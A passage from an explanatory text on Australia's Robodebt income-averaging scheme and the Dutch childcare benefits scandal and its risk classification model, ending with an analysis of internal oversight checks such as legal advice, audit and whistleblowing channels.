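Some of the people developing the scheme had doubts from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists their objections. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers, policy staff or outside groups. Her colleague Jason Ryman shared her reservations but felt he had no time to delay.

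Late that year, Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that the proposal was "flawed" for the same reason. LSJ reports no evidence that the department passed on the legal advice at the time. But in January 2015 another manager, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services by email that Social Services did not support the proposal. He thought it was probably unlawful and would produce inaccurate results.

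In February Human Services briefed two ministers, Marise Payne at Human Services and Scott Morrison, later prime minister, at Social Services. According to Social Services, the briefing noted, the scheme would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March, however, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required and that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. It did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

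The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away. The number of planned reviews had not changed, and the expected savings were nearly the same. Legalising averaging would have meant retrospectively changing the basis of people's benefits, which would have been very hard to get through parliament.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of business integrity, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. According to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*, he did so despite knowing about the 2014 advice. Other members of the Cabinet committee may have believed they were approving a faster version of the old process, because the proposal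 described it that way.

### The pilot and the staff who objected

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. At that rate, about 60 per cent of reviews under the full scheme would end in a debt that was probably inaccurate because it came from averaging, according to extracts from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Human Services launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the system.

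These percentages are measures of how often the department used averaging, not error rates. Some of the people did owe money, and a few may have owed more than the software calculated. To find the error rate, Human Services could have collected pay records for a few hundred randomly chosen cases and compared the real debts with the averaged ones. Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, studied error rates in the tax data in 2017, but the data it received contained a mistake that limited the value of its results. Even a perfect study of the tax data would have missed the main problem, which was how the department used the data.

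Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw the problem in individual files. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk, saying that staff were being asked to ignore evidence that no debt existed and "to commit a fraudulent act". A year later she wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, because she feared that Campbell was being misled about how much the process had changed.

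In 2016, senior managers told the minister, Alan Tudge, about record numbers of reviews and large savings but left staff concerns and system faults out of their briefings. He could therefore have sincerely believed, for part of that year, that the scheme was working better than it was.

That changed over the summer. Newspapers reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and in December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to Tudge explaining how averaging produced them. In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink employee told a journalist about the same problem. Less than 15 minutes after hearing of the employee's allegations, Tudge dictated a response that did not address incorrect debts. He also asked Campbell to call him about the allegations.

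The whistleblower said that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Officers therefore could not act on proof of an error even when it was in the file, which made any review nominal. Human Services publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, although it had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check.

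The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Individual deaths may have led to reviews of those people's cases, but neither department responded by reviewing the scheme as a whole.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave investigators a new legal opinion, which one of its own lawyers had written after the inquiry began. The lawyer wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if people failed to provide information, but cited no statute or case that allowed this. The Royal Commission concluded that pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice.

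Social Services withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman's office until the office asked for earlier advice. When officials handed it over, they said Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original plan had also let people correct it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. The NACC found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

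The resulting report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), criticised how the department had planned, tested and explained the scheme. It also recognised that the department had moved difficult fact-finding onto recipients, as The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) noted. But it did not challenge the legality of averaging, and it found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The software could do that if someone entered every payslip, but it used averaging for people who had not.

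Human Services employees had a lot of input into the Ombudsman's report, and ministers and officials then cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The deception may therefore have made people who had no part in it overconfident in the system. A new minister or a manager in another department who read the Ombudsman's conclusions had reasonable grounds to trust it.

The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave the issue out of its next report. In that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on its recommendations.

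### Rulings that changed one case at a time

People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they understood their debt notices well enough to object. Its members cancelled some debts because averaging could not prove them. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman published his report, one ruling explicitly found the method unlawful.

Human Services applied each tribunal ruling only to the case concerned and continued averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed rulings it disagreed with, and under its arrangements with Social Services it should have referred such important decisions to that department. It did neither until mid-2018, when it referred one decision. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that challenges to averaging had succeeded.

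Terry Carney, who served on the tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled against Robodebt in 2017. He told the Royal Commission that Human Services normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened an important policy. The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* reports that the department never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable. Carney applied for another term that year but did not get one. The article does not establish why.

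Other warnings reached senior officials. In July 2017 a barrister, Peter Hanks, told a legal conference that averaging was unlawful, and a Human Services lawyer sent Campbell a summary. That month a tax office director told Human Services to stop using tax office data unless it could give assurances about how it was using the data.

The ruling referred in 2018 drew on an article by Carney, and both prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft, which arrived in August, advised that the law did not permit averaging. The draft was never completed, and nobody acted on it.

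### Masterton, Amato and the end of averaging

Two recipients, Masterton and Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish a debt for Masterton, whose income had varied. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also followed the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

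In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government then settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November, nearly five years after its own lawyers first pointed out the problem, it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone.

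The two women succeeded partly because Human Services could not treat a court decision as one more individual case. Until then, the department could settle, ignore or withhold nearly everything that threatened the scheme.

### Did the leaders believe in it?

Some officials overestimated how reliable income averaging was. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews in 2017, told the Royal Commission that people in the department thought they could rely on tax data when they could not contact an employer. She conceded that this was "a flawed assumption". The mistake was easy to make because the annual totals came from an official source and were probably mostly right.

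The pilots had shown that most people did not reply. This weakened the reasonable-sounding defence that averaging, as a fallback, would harm few people if those with wrong estimates had a fair chance to correct them and nearly all did. Low harm also would not have justified departing from a law that based benefits on actual fortnightly income.

Managers measured success by completed reviews and savings, which made these problems harder to see because false debts counted towards the savings just as real ones did. The break-even rule normally treats an error as a loss to the organisation, but under Robodebt an error against a recipient looked like a gain until somebody overturned it. A manager who took the figures at face value could therefore become more confident as the scheme did more harm.

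But overconfidence does not explain well why officials concealed what they did. People who think a method is lawful have little reason to hide it from Cabinet or invent a history of it for the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission found that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debts, including through averaging. It also found that Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, held back advice about the legal risk because she knew executives did not want it. The NACC later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

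The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, attributed much of this to public servants' eagerness to find the savings that ministers wanted. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes her saying that the saga showed how things can go wrong through "venality, incompetence and cowardice". Of these three causes, only incompetence is easily consistent with honest overconfidence.

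According to the government response, the department carried out 220,439 reviews in the phase before 2017, 681,292 in the phase that began early that year, and 247,459 in another that began in October 2018. About 81 per cent of these reviews therefore belonged to the later phases, after newspapers, charities and staff had publicly described the errors. Former ministers say they stopped the scheme when they learned of its problems. The government rejected this claim. It belonged to a rival party and had an interest in blaming them, but the dates of the tribunal's rulings and the lawyers' advice support its position.

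Overconfidence probably helps explain why some people accepted Robodebt in 2015 and 2016. The pursuit of savings and deference to ministers explain much better why it continued. An accurate error rate might have persuaded a few leaders to stop the scheme in 2017, but several already knew enough to do so.

### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of A$1,960 each, and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Some of those debts were probably at least partly valid, so Robodebt also cost the government money that the old reviews might have recovered. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. That number may include people whose debts were cancelled before they paid them.

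Recipients had also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. They received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence of what ministers and officials had known, and the recipients' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024.

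The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, worth up to A$548.5 million. SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* divides this into A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would get nothing, so compensation also depended on people receiving and answering a notice.

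The headnote to the judgment approving the settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), refers to "ministerial incompetence" and to officials knowing of the illegality or being recklessly indifferent to it. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the claim that officials deliberately or recklessly misused their powers. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

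### The 57 recommendations

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counts 56 and a "closing observation" that parliament should repeal the law that gives Cabinet documents special secrecy. It accepted all 56, some only in principle, and rejected the observation.

Several of the Commission's recommendations address points at which officials had buried a warning. Budget proposals should state whether they need a change in the law, and departments should finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. Important tribunal rulings should reach senior officials, and public servants should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Commission also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions.

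The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists 11 of the first 24 recommendations as implemented as of November 2024, including the rule on budget proposals and better ways for front-line staff to give feedback. The other 13 were still in progress, including the audit body and a general law on automated decisions. The NACC reported in March 2026 that the government had since made the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

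A feedback process is useful only if managers act on what they hear. In 2016, Taylor could already write to a supervisor and a help desk, but neither stopped the false debts.

### Proceedings against individuals

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in April 2024 not to investigate. The NACC's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent reviewer, Geoffrey Nettle, recommended investigating all six. The NACC heard 39 witnesses in private during the investigation that followed.

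Its report of March 2026 found that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Campbell, Morrison, Musolino and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. Morrison, the former prime minister, welcomed the outcome and said it cleared him of misleading Cabinet (Morrison, 2026, *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*).

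The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the NACC lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the investigation. The NACC could still find corruption because its own findings required proof only on the balance of probabilities.

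In July 2026 a Services Australia employee alleged that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If her allegation is true, the agency has given its staff a strong reason to keep quiet about errors they find.

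## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For roughly a decade until 2019, Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The algorithm often blamed for it chose which claims officials should check. An official then made each decision, including any order to repay, under very harsh rules.

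### How a small error became a large debt

Since 2005, the Dutch government has reimbursed part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at 33.3 per cent for families with high incomes and up to 96 per cent for those with low incomes. The tax authority's Benefits department pays the money in advance, works out the final entitlement later and reclaims any excess. Until 2011 its computer system was so inadequate that the department could check claims only after paying them, sometimes up to five years later, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

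Parents have to pay the rest of the bill themselves. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and she is entitled to 90 per cent of it, or €13,500. She should pay the other €1,500 but pays only €1,400. If the department reimbursed 90 per cent of the €14,900 spent, she would owe it €90. Under the "all or nothing" approach it used until 2019, officials could set her entitlement at zero and reclaim the full €13,500. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. Poorer parents usually owed more because they had received more.

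In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for most disputes with the government, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had to run like a machine because it would handle so many payments.

Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan they could afford, unless officials decided the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence. In that case, the mother in the example would have had to pay €562.50 a month for two years. If she couldn't, the department could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Amnesty International found that officials automatically applied the label of intent or gross negligence to parents they already regarded as fraudsters if the debt exceeded €3,000, without checking the parents' intentions.

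### The risk classification model

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, promised parliament more checks before payment. The department chose whom to check with a new *risk classification model*, which it used for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019.

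Each month, before making payments, the department ran its draft decisions on new and changed claims through the model. Staff had trained the model on thousands of earlier claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so a claim scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The finance ministry described the scoring in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The model used indicators such as income, existing benefit debts, number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare had made more mistakes in the earlier claims, the model would add to the score beyond that distance. It gave more weight to indicators that were better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

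Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. The department told investigators that it aimed to have officials check every claim above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores. In practice, the number checked depended on how many officials were available.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The department included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more mistakes in claims by foreigners, some of whom struggled with the forms. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score, but not enough by itself to put the claim among the highest-scoring. As the model's data came to include more correct claims from foreigners, the indicator lost its predictive value, and the department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

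The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated this use of nationality and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It found the use unlawful because the department could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory because nothing objectively justified it. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence.

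The model treated a person with Dutch and another nationality exactly like someone who was only Dutch, although Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists dual nationality as a risk factor in the scandal. However, officials did look up second nationalities in some group fraud investigations, and the department kept records of them that it had no right to keep.

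Removing the citizenship indicator left some information about nationality in the model. Another indicator measured how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number. According to the department's own documents, its purpose was to find out how long the person had been in the country. In a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that this could be linked to nationality. It also reported that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whose claims the model selected and officials reviewed from 2014 to 2019.

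### What the reviewing official was told

The official who received a selected claim could see the file, but did not know its score or why the model had selected it. Hiding the score has some merit, because a reviewer who sees a score of 0.95 may stop looking for reasons to approve the claim. But an official who cannot see the reasons for a selection can't tell that a claim ranks highly partly because the applicant is foreign, or report that the model keeps making the same mistake.

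Officials checked the claim against the legal requirements and often asked the parent for documents. New applicants received nothing during this review, which could take several months. Amnesty International says that selection immediately led to suspended payments, but according to the ministry, people with existing claims kept receiving their old amount and waited only for the increase.

The department later examined a sample of these files in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of how officials handled the selected claims. The sample included 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped. Officials had written to 92 of these parents for information and received no complete reply from 88, but sent a reminder to only six of those 88. By law, they should have sent a reminder and waited for its deadline to pass before stopping the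 benefit. Some parents may have replied, since the ministry admits that the department sometimes lost documents or failed to record them.

Officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70 per cent of the claims the model selected. That figure includes people whose paperwork never arrived, but a manager could easily mistake it for proof that the model was good at finding errors. Suppose that 30 of 100 selected claims contain a real error and officials cut all of them. If officials also cut benefits for half of the other 70 parents because their paperwork is incomplete, they will have cut 65 claims. A manager who counts every cut as an error found would then put the model's success rate at 65 per cent, although only 30 per cent of the claims were wrong.

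The department then added claims that officials had reviewed to the model's training data. If it recorded a claim with missing papers as incorrect, the model would have learned to associate similar families with errors, when those families may only have had trouble with official letters. The department also trained the model on some randomly chosen claims, which would have covered a broader mix of families but would not have corrected any claims that officials had wrongly judged incorrect.

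### How many families came through the model

The model selected almost 93,000 claims, 26,054 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit, from just over 80,000 people. By January 2024, the agency that compensates the scandal's victims had recognised about 5,500 of these people as victims. *What the Dutch benefits scandal and policy's focus on ‘fraud’ can teach*, an article from the University of Amsterdam, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at 35,000 or more. On those figures, the model selected at most about one in six victims.

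This estimate is rough because the two numbers count victims differently and the agency had not finished its work. Some of the 5,500 may also have suffered from a different check on another occasion. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), which describes a policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Amnesty International, which severely criticised the model, called it a small but important part of the scandal.

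Families came into trouble in several ways, and some experienced more than one of them.

| Route | How families came into it | What did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A high score on a new or changed claim | Delay and missing papers, followed by strict law |
| Group fraud investigation | Using a childcare agency that officials suspected | Officials stopped everyone's payments before examining individual parents |
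| Other checks | A large benefit, an earlier warning on the file or a check after payment | Strict law, sometimes years after the parents had spent the money |
| Intent or gross negligence label | A debt from any other route, especially a large one | No affordable repayment plan |

A team called CAF, set up in the summer of 2013 to catch organisers of large-scale fraud, carried out the group investigations. It mostly investigated childcare agencies, and the department stopped payments to all the parents who used a suspected agency, sometimes without warning. Officials accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress. In the CAF 11 case, the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families.

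Nationality was a factor in some group investigations. According to Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials identified the applicants by searching a database, which did not require a risk score.

The department had begun stopping benefits for whole groups of parents before 2013. It had already made parents at one agency, De Appelbloesem, repay large sums, so officials could do this kind of harm without the model.

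The label of intent or gross negligence made a debt worse, whichever route had led to it. The department applied it to 3,085 of the childcare claims the model had selected, or about 12 per cent, but to fewer than 1 per cent of the rent claims. Its study suggests this may be because officials sometimes applied the label to any debt above a certain amount, and childcare debts tended to be larger. If so, the label depended much more on the size of a parent's debt than on whether she had been honest.

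### Did the model make the treatment harsher?

The same study compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 that the department had checked because the benefit was large. Officials treated both groups in much the same way. The researchers had included some parents because they were known victims. Of the other 500 people in each group, the compensation agency had recognised 146 in the model's group and 145 in the other as victims. Officials telephoned people in the model's group slightly more often, but they also marked more of their files for a manual check of any later change (39 per cent against 31 per cent).

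This is good evidence that families were harmed mostly by how they were treated after selection, and that a family chosen by a much simpler method would have fared about as badly. The department was investigating itself, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group was also not fully independent of the model, because the department chose the group using some of the same prepared data.

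More importantly, the study did not test whether the model had chosen the right people. If a model selects a disproportionate number of single mothers and foreigners for checks, those groups will suffer more, even if officials treat everyone they check equally harshly. A comparison limited to people selected for checks cannot measure this harm.

The model also had some influence on the group investigations. In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that the department had not used it for CAF investigations. Four months later the ministry corrected that statement, because staff who assessed fraud signals had added risk scores to their files and could pass them to CAF investigators. Nobody has established how often a score affected what the investigators did.

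### Warnings the government received

Ministers heard about the harsh repayments early. Lodewijk Asscher, whose social affairs ministry was responsible for childcare policy, learned from officials in early 2013 that parents at De Appelbloesem had to repay large sums. In August, his officials called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents whom an agency had misled with offers of "free childcare". Victims and people acting on their behalf later sent letters. Asscher told the parliamentary inquiry that he had not known how many parents were affected. In late 2014, officials also told Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, about the all-or-nothing approach, and he asked questions but did not change it.

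In 2013, the deputy ombudsman questioned the model's use of nationality. After the department explained how the model worked, he accepted that the rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice. The department kept using nationality as an indicator for another five years.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the Benefits department, reviewed CAF 11 and wrote in an internal memo that the department had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. She was right, but she had no power to make the department pay. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

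The National Ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion that August, in a report whose title translates as "No power play but fair play". He found that the department had treated the CAF 11 families disproportionately harshly. But his report covered only that group, which made it easy to treat the case as exceptional. Menno Snel, who became the responsible junior minister in October, said he regarded it as isolated until March 2019. Parents caught in other investigations had to wait while the government discussed damages for the CAF 11 families.

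The data protection authority also received a warning in 2017, but the tax authority gave it false answers. Nextens, a Dutch tax news site, traces the case to two childcare businesses. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered that officials were recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, and a nursery in Almere complained that half of its parents, nearly all with foreign backgrounds, had lost their benefit. In July 2017 the tax authority denied holding data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants or using nationality to select people for checks. The head of the Benefits department corrected these statements in April 2019, when investigators visited its offices. By then the department had removed citizenship from the childcare model.

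### Why the courts did not stop it sooner

Parents could object and then go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach. The tax authority had sought rulings that would confirm it. Officials could then cite those rulings to tell anyone who complained that the law left them no choice. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the courts had helped sustain a harsher application of the law than the law required.

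On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its earlier position and allowed officials to reclaim an amount in proportion to the error, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill no longer had to lose the whole benefit. Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime, so the court could have reached this interpretation years earlier.

These rulings are an important difference from Robodebt, where officials avoided appealing against tribunal decisions that could have stopped the scheme. A Dutch official who thought the method lawful in 2015 could cite decisions by the country's highest administrative court, which makes honest error more plausible in the Dutch case, at least about the law. It does not excuse ignoring evidence in individual files or stopping a whole group's payments before examining anyone.

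### The press, parliament and the end of the cabinet

The scandal became widely known from 2018, largely through reporting by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers about it. An official advisory committee concluded in November 2019 that the tax authority had shown institutional bias against the CAF 11 parents. Further reports in March 2020 showed that the problems went well beyond that case.

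Parliament then set up its own inquiry, which questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), came out on 17 December and blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts for breaching basic principles of the rule of law. The inquiry had struggled to get complete information from the government, and found that ministers themselves had often received poor information. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

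The inquiry's terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality. The report that led to the cabinet's resignation therefore dealt mostly with group investigations, repayment rules and the label of intent, and mentioned the model only briefly. When Amnesty International published its report that October, Leijten asked the government to release the model. The finance ministry replied that it could not turn the software into readable documents, but released more than 70 papers about it.

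In December 2021 the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the storage of second nationalities and the use of nationality in the model and in fraud investigations. Taxpayers bore the cost, so the fine was more a public rebuke than a financial deterrent to the officials responsible.

A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024. Its chairman, van Nispen (2024), opened his speech by quoting a mother who had received a demand for €125,000. The inquiry found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and did not correct for bias. It also held parliament and the press partly responsible for creating what Dutch News calls a "hype" about fraud. Both had therefore added to the pressure behind the scandal, which they later helped expose.

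### Did leaders overrate the model?

The department overestimated what the model could detect. According to the 2024 inquiry, the model was meant to find claims likely to contain errors, but the department confused this with finding fraud. A high score could not show whether a parent had lied or misread a form. The finance ministry also admitted that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its output as a whole. Staff did not properly consider these until late 2019. Confidence before then that the model worked fairly was overprecision, meaning more certainty than the evidence allowed.

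There is little sign that ministers or senior officials had strong beliefs about the model's accuracy. They still had an official review every claim it selected, rather than letting it replace human decisions. In November 2019 the department stopped using the model because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. If leaders had thought the model indispensable, they would probably have found other staff for that work.

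A more accurate model would not have solved the main problem either. The mother who paid €100 too little had made a real error, so a perfect model would have correctly selected her claim, and an official could still have demanded €13,500. A low error rate can make such a system look better than it is if nobody has asked whether the penalty fits the error. Leaders needed to know how many of the parents repaying a full year's benefit had used childcare and paid nearly all of their share.

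Political pressure explains more. The governments formed in 2010 and 2012 both promised tougher action on fraud, and the first also cut the tax authority's budget. After the Bulgarian case, Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a ministerial committee that called for a hard line. Rutte later acknowledged that this emphasis may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces the growing focus on fraud to the 1990s, long before the model existed.

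The Benefits department was also under financial pressure. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on the condition that it recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. If the average parent lost €10,000, the department could meet the target with 2,500 cases, whether or not the parents deserved to lose the money. As with Robodebt, wrongful debts could look like savings. Weekers said he knew about the plan but not how the department would carry it out.

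Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, relate the scandal to research on administrative burdens, the time and effort people must spend to obtain what they are entitled to. Such burdens can be a way of making policy indirectly, because they discourage people from claiming. They explain the case of the 88 parents who did not send complete papers better than trust in software does. The demand for documents, the missing reminder and the strict rules were enough to make those parents lose their benefit, even if no politician wanted that.

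Politics is not a complete explanation, because Rutte's committee stated in late 2013 that deliberate fraud and honest mistakes were different and that officials should act proportionately. By then the department was doing the opposite, and the committee had almost no influence on it. Ministers have an interest in claiming that they did not know, but the inquiry found that Wiebes, for example, had received figures on the CAF team's results without being told about its methods. A minister who saw only those figures could have become overconfident in the officials running the investigations, even if he had never thought about the model.

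### Compensation and what replaced the model

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), the cabinet's response to the first inquiry, included a decree to pay this flat sum quickly. Parents with greater losses could receive more. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received a payment.

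A flat sum is quick to pay because officials don't have to calculate each family's losses first. The larger claims took much longer, partly because the procedure was complex and politicians kept changing its requirements. According to the University of Amsterdam article, published in February 2025, many families were still struggling financially and legally. Palmen, whose 2017 advice to compensate the CAF 11 parents was not followed, became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

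Money can do little to repair some of the harm. Authorities placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents in care, though the debts may not have caused every placement. Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) is about the lasting effects on these children, including damaged relationships with their parents.

Being selected by the model does not automatically entitle a person to compensation. The finance ministry began considering a separate payment in 2022, and in December 2024 it still described its study as one factor in deciding whether to offer anything. A person who waited several months for a benefit because of a discriminatory score, but never had to repay anything, could therefore fall outside the main compensation scheme.

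The department says it will never use the old model again except for research, but that it cannot check every claim by hand and still needs a way to choose which ones to check. By late 2024 it was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit, and planned to finish assessing the model's effects on privacy and human rights before using it regularly. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

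## Internal checks: legal advice, risk functions, audit and boards

Australian government lawyers doubted that income averaging was legal before Robodebt began, and Sandra Palmen told her superiors in 2017 that the Dutch tax authority should compensate the CAF 11 parents. They were right, but their organisations carried on. Their advice was an *internal check*, an oversight mechanism that an organisation's own leaders can fund, staff, overrule or abolish. Internal checks catch many ordinary mistakes because most leaders want to know about their organisation's mistakes. The checks are much less reliable when leaders are sure that a system works, or badly need it to work.

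### Four questions to ask about a check

The cases so far suggest four questions for judging whether a check can survive a confident leadership:

- Who can switch the check off?
- Do the people who run it have their own information?
- Can they stop a decision?
- Can they act without management's permission?

These questions are a synthesis of the cases, not an established test, but they build on a definition from political science. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

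This definition covers a director who runs an automated system and the committee that questions her about it. It would still cover them even if she supplied all the committee's figures, the consequences came only after a million wrong decisions, and the chief executive could disband the committee next week. The four questions are meant to expose those weaknesses.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials or organisations. A chief executive can be open and conscientious, and so accountable in the second sense, even if nobody at her company could stop her from making a mistake.

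The table applies the questions to six internal checks. Arrangements vary, so the entries describe what is usual.

| Check | Who can switch it off | Own information | Can stop a decision | Can act unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers | The executives they advise | The law, but often not the facts | Only if managers need their approval | Seldom |
| Risk and compliance teams | Senior management, through budgets | Some | Where their approval is compulsory | Within their remit |
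| Independent model validators | Senior management | Yes, if they can run their own tests | Yes, if policy lets them reject a model | On a schedule |
| Internal audit | The board | Yes, from any record | No | Yes, within an agreed plan |
| Whistleblowing channel | Whoever runs it | What staff see in their work | No | Yes |
| Board committee | The full board or a controlling shareholder | Mostly what executives send | Yes | Yes |

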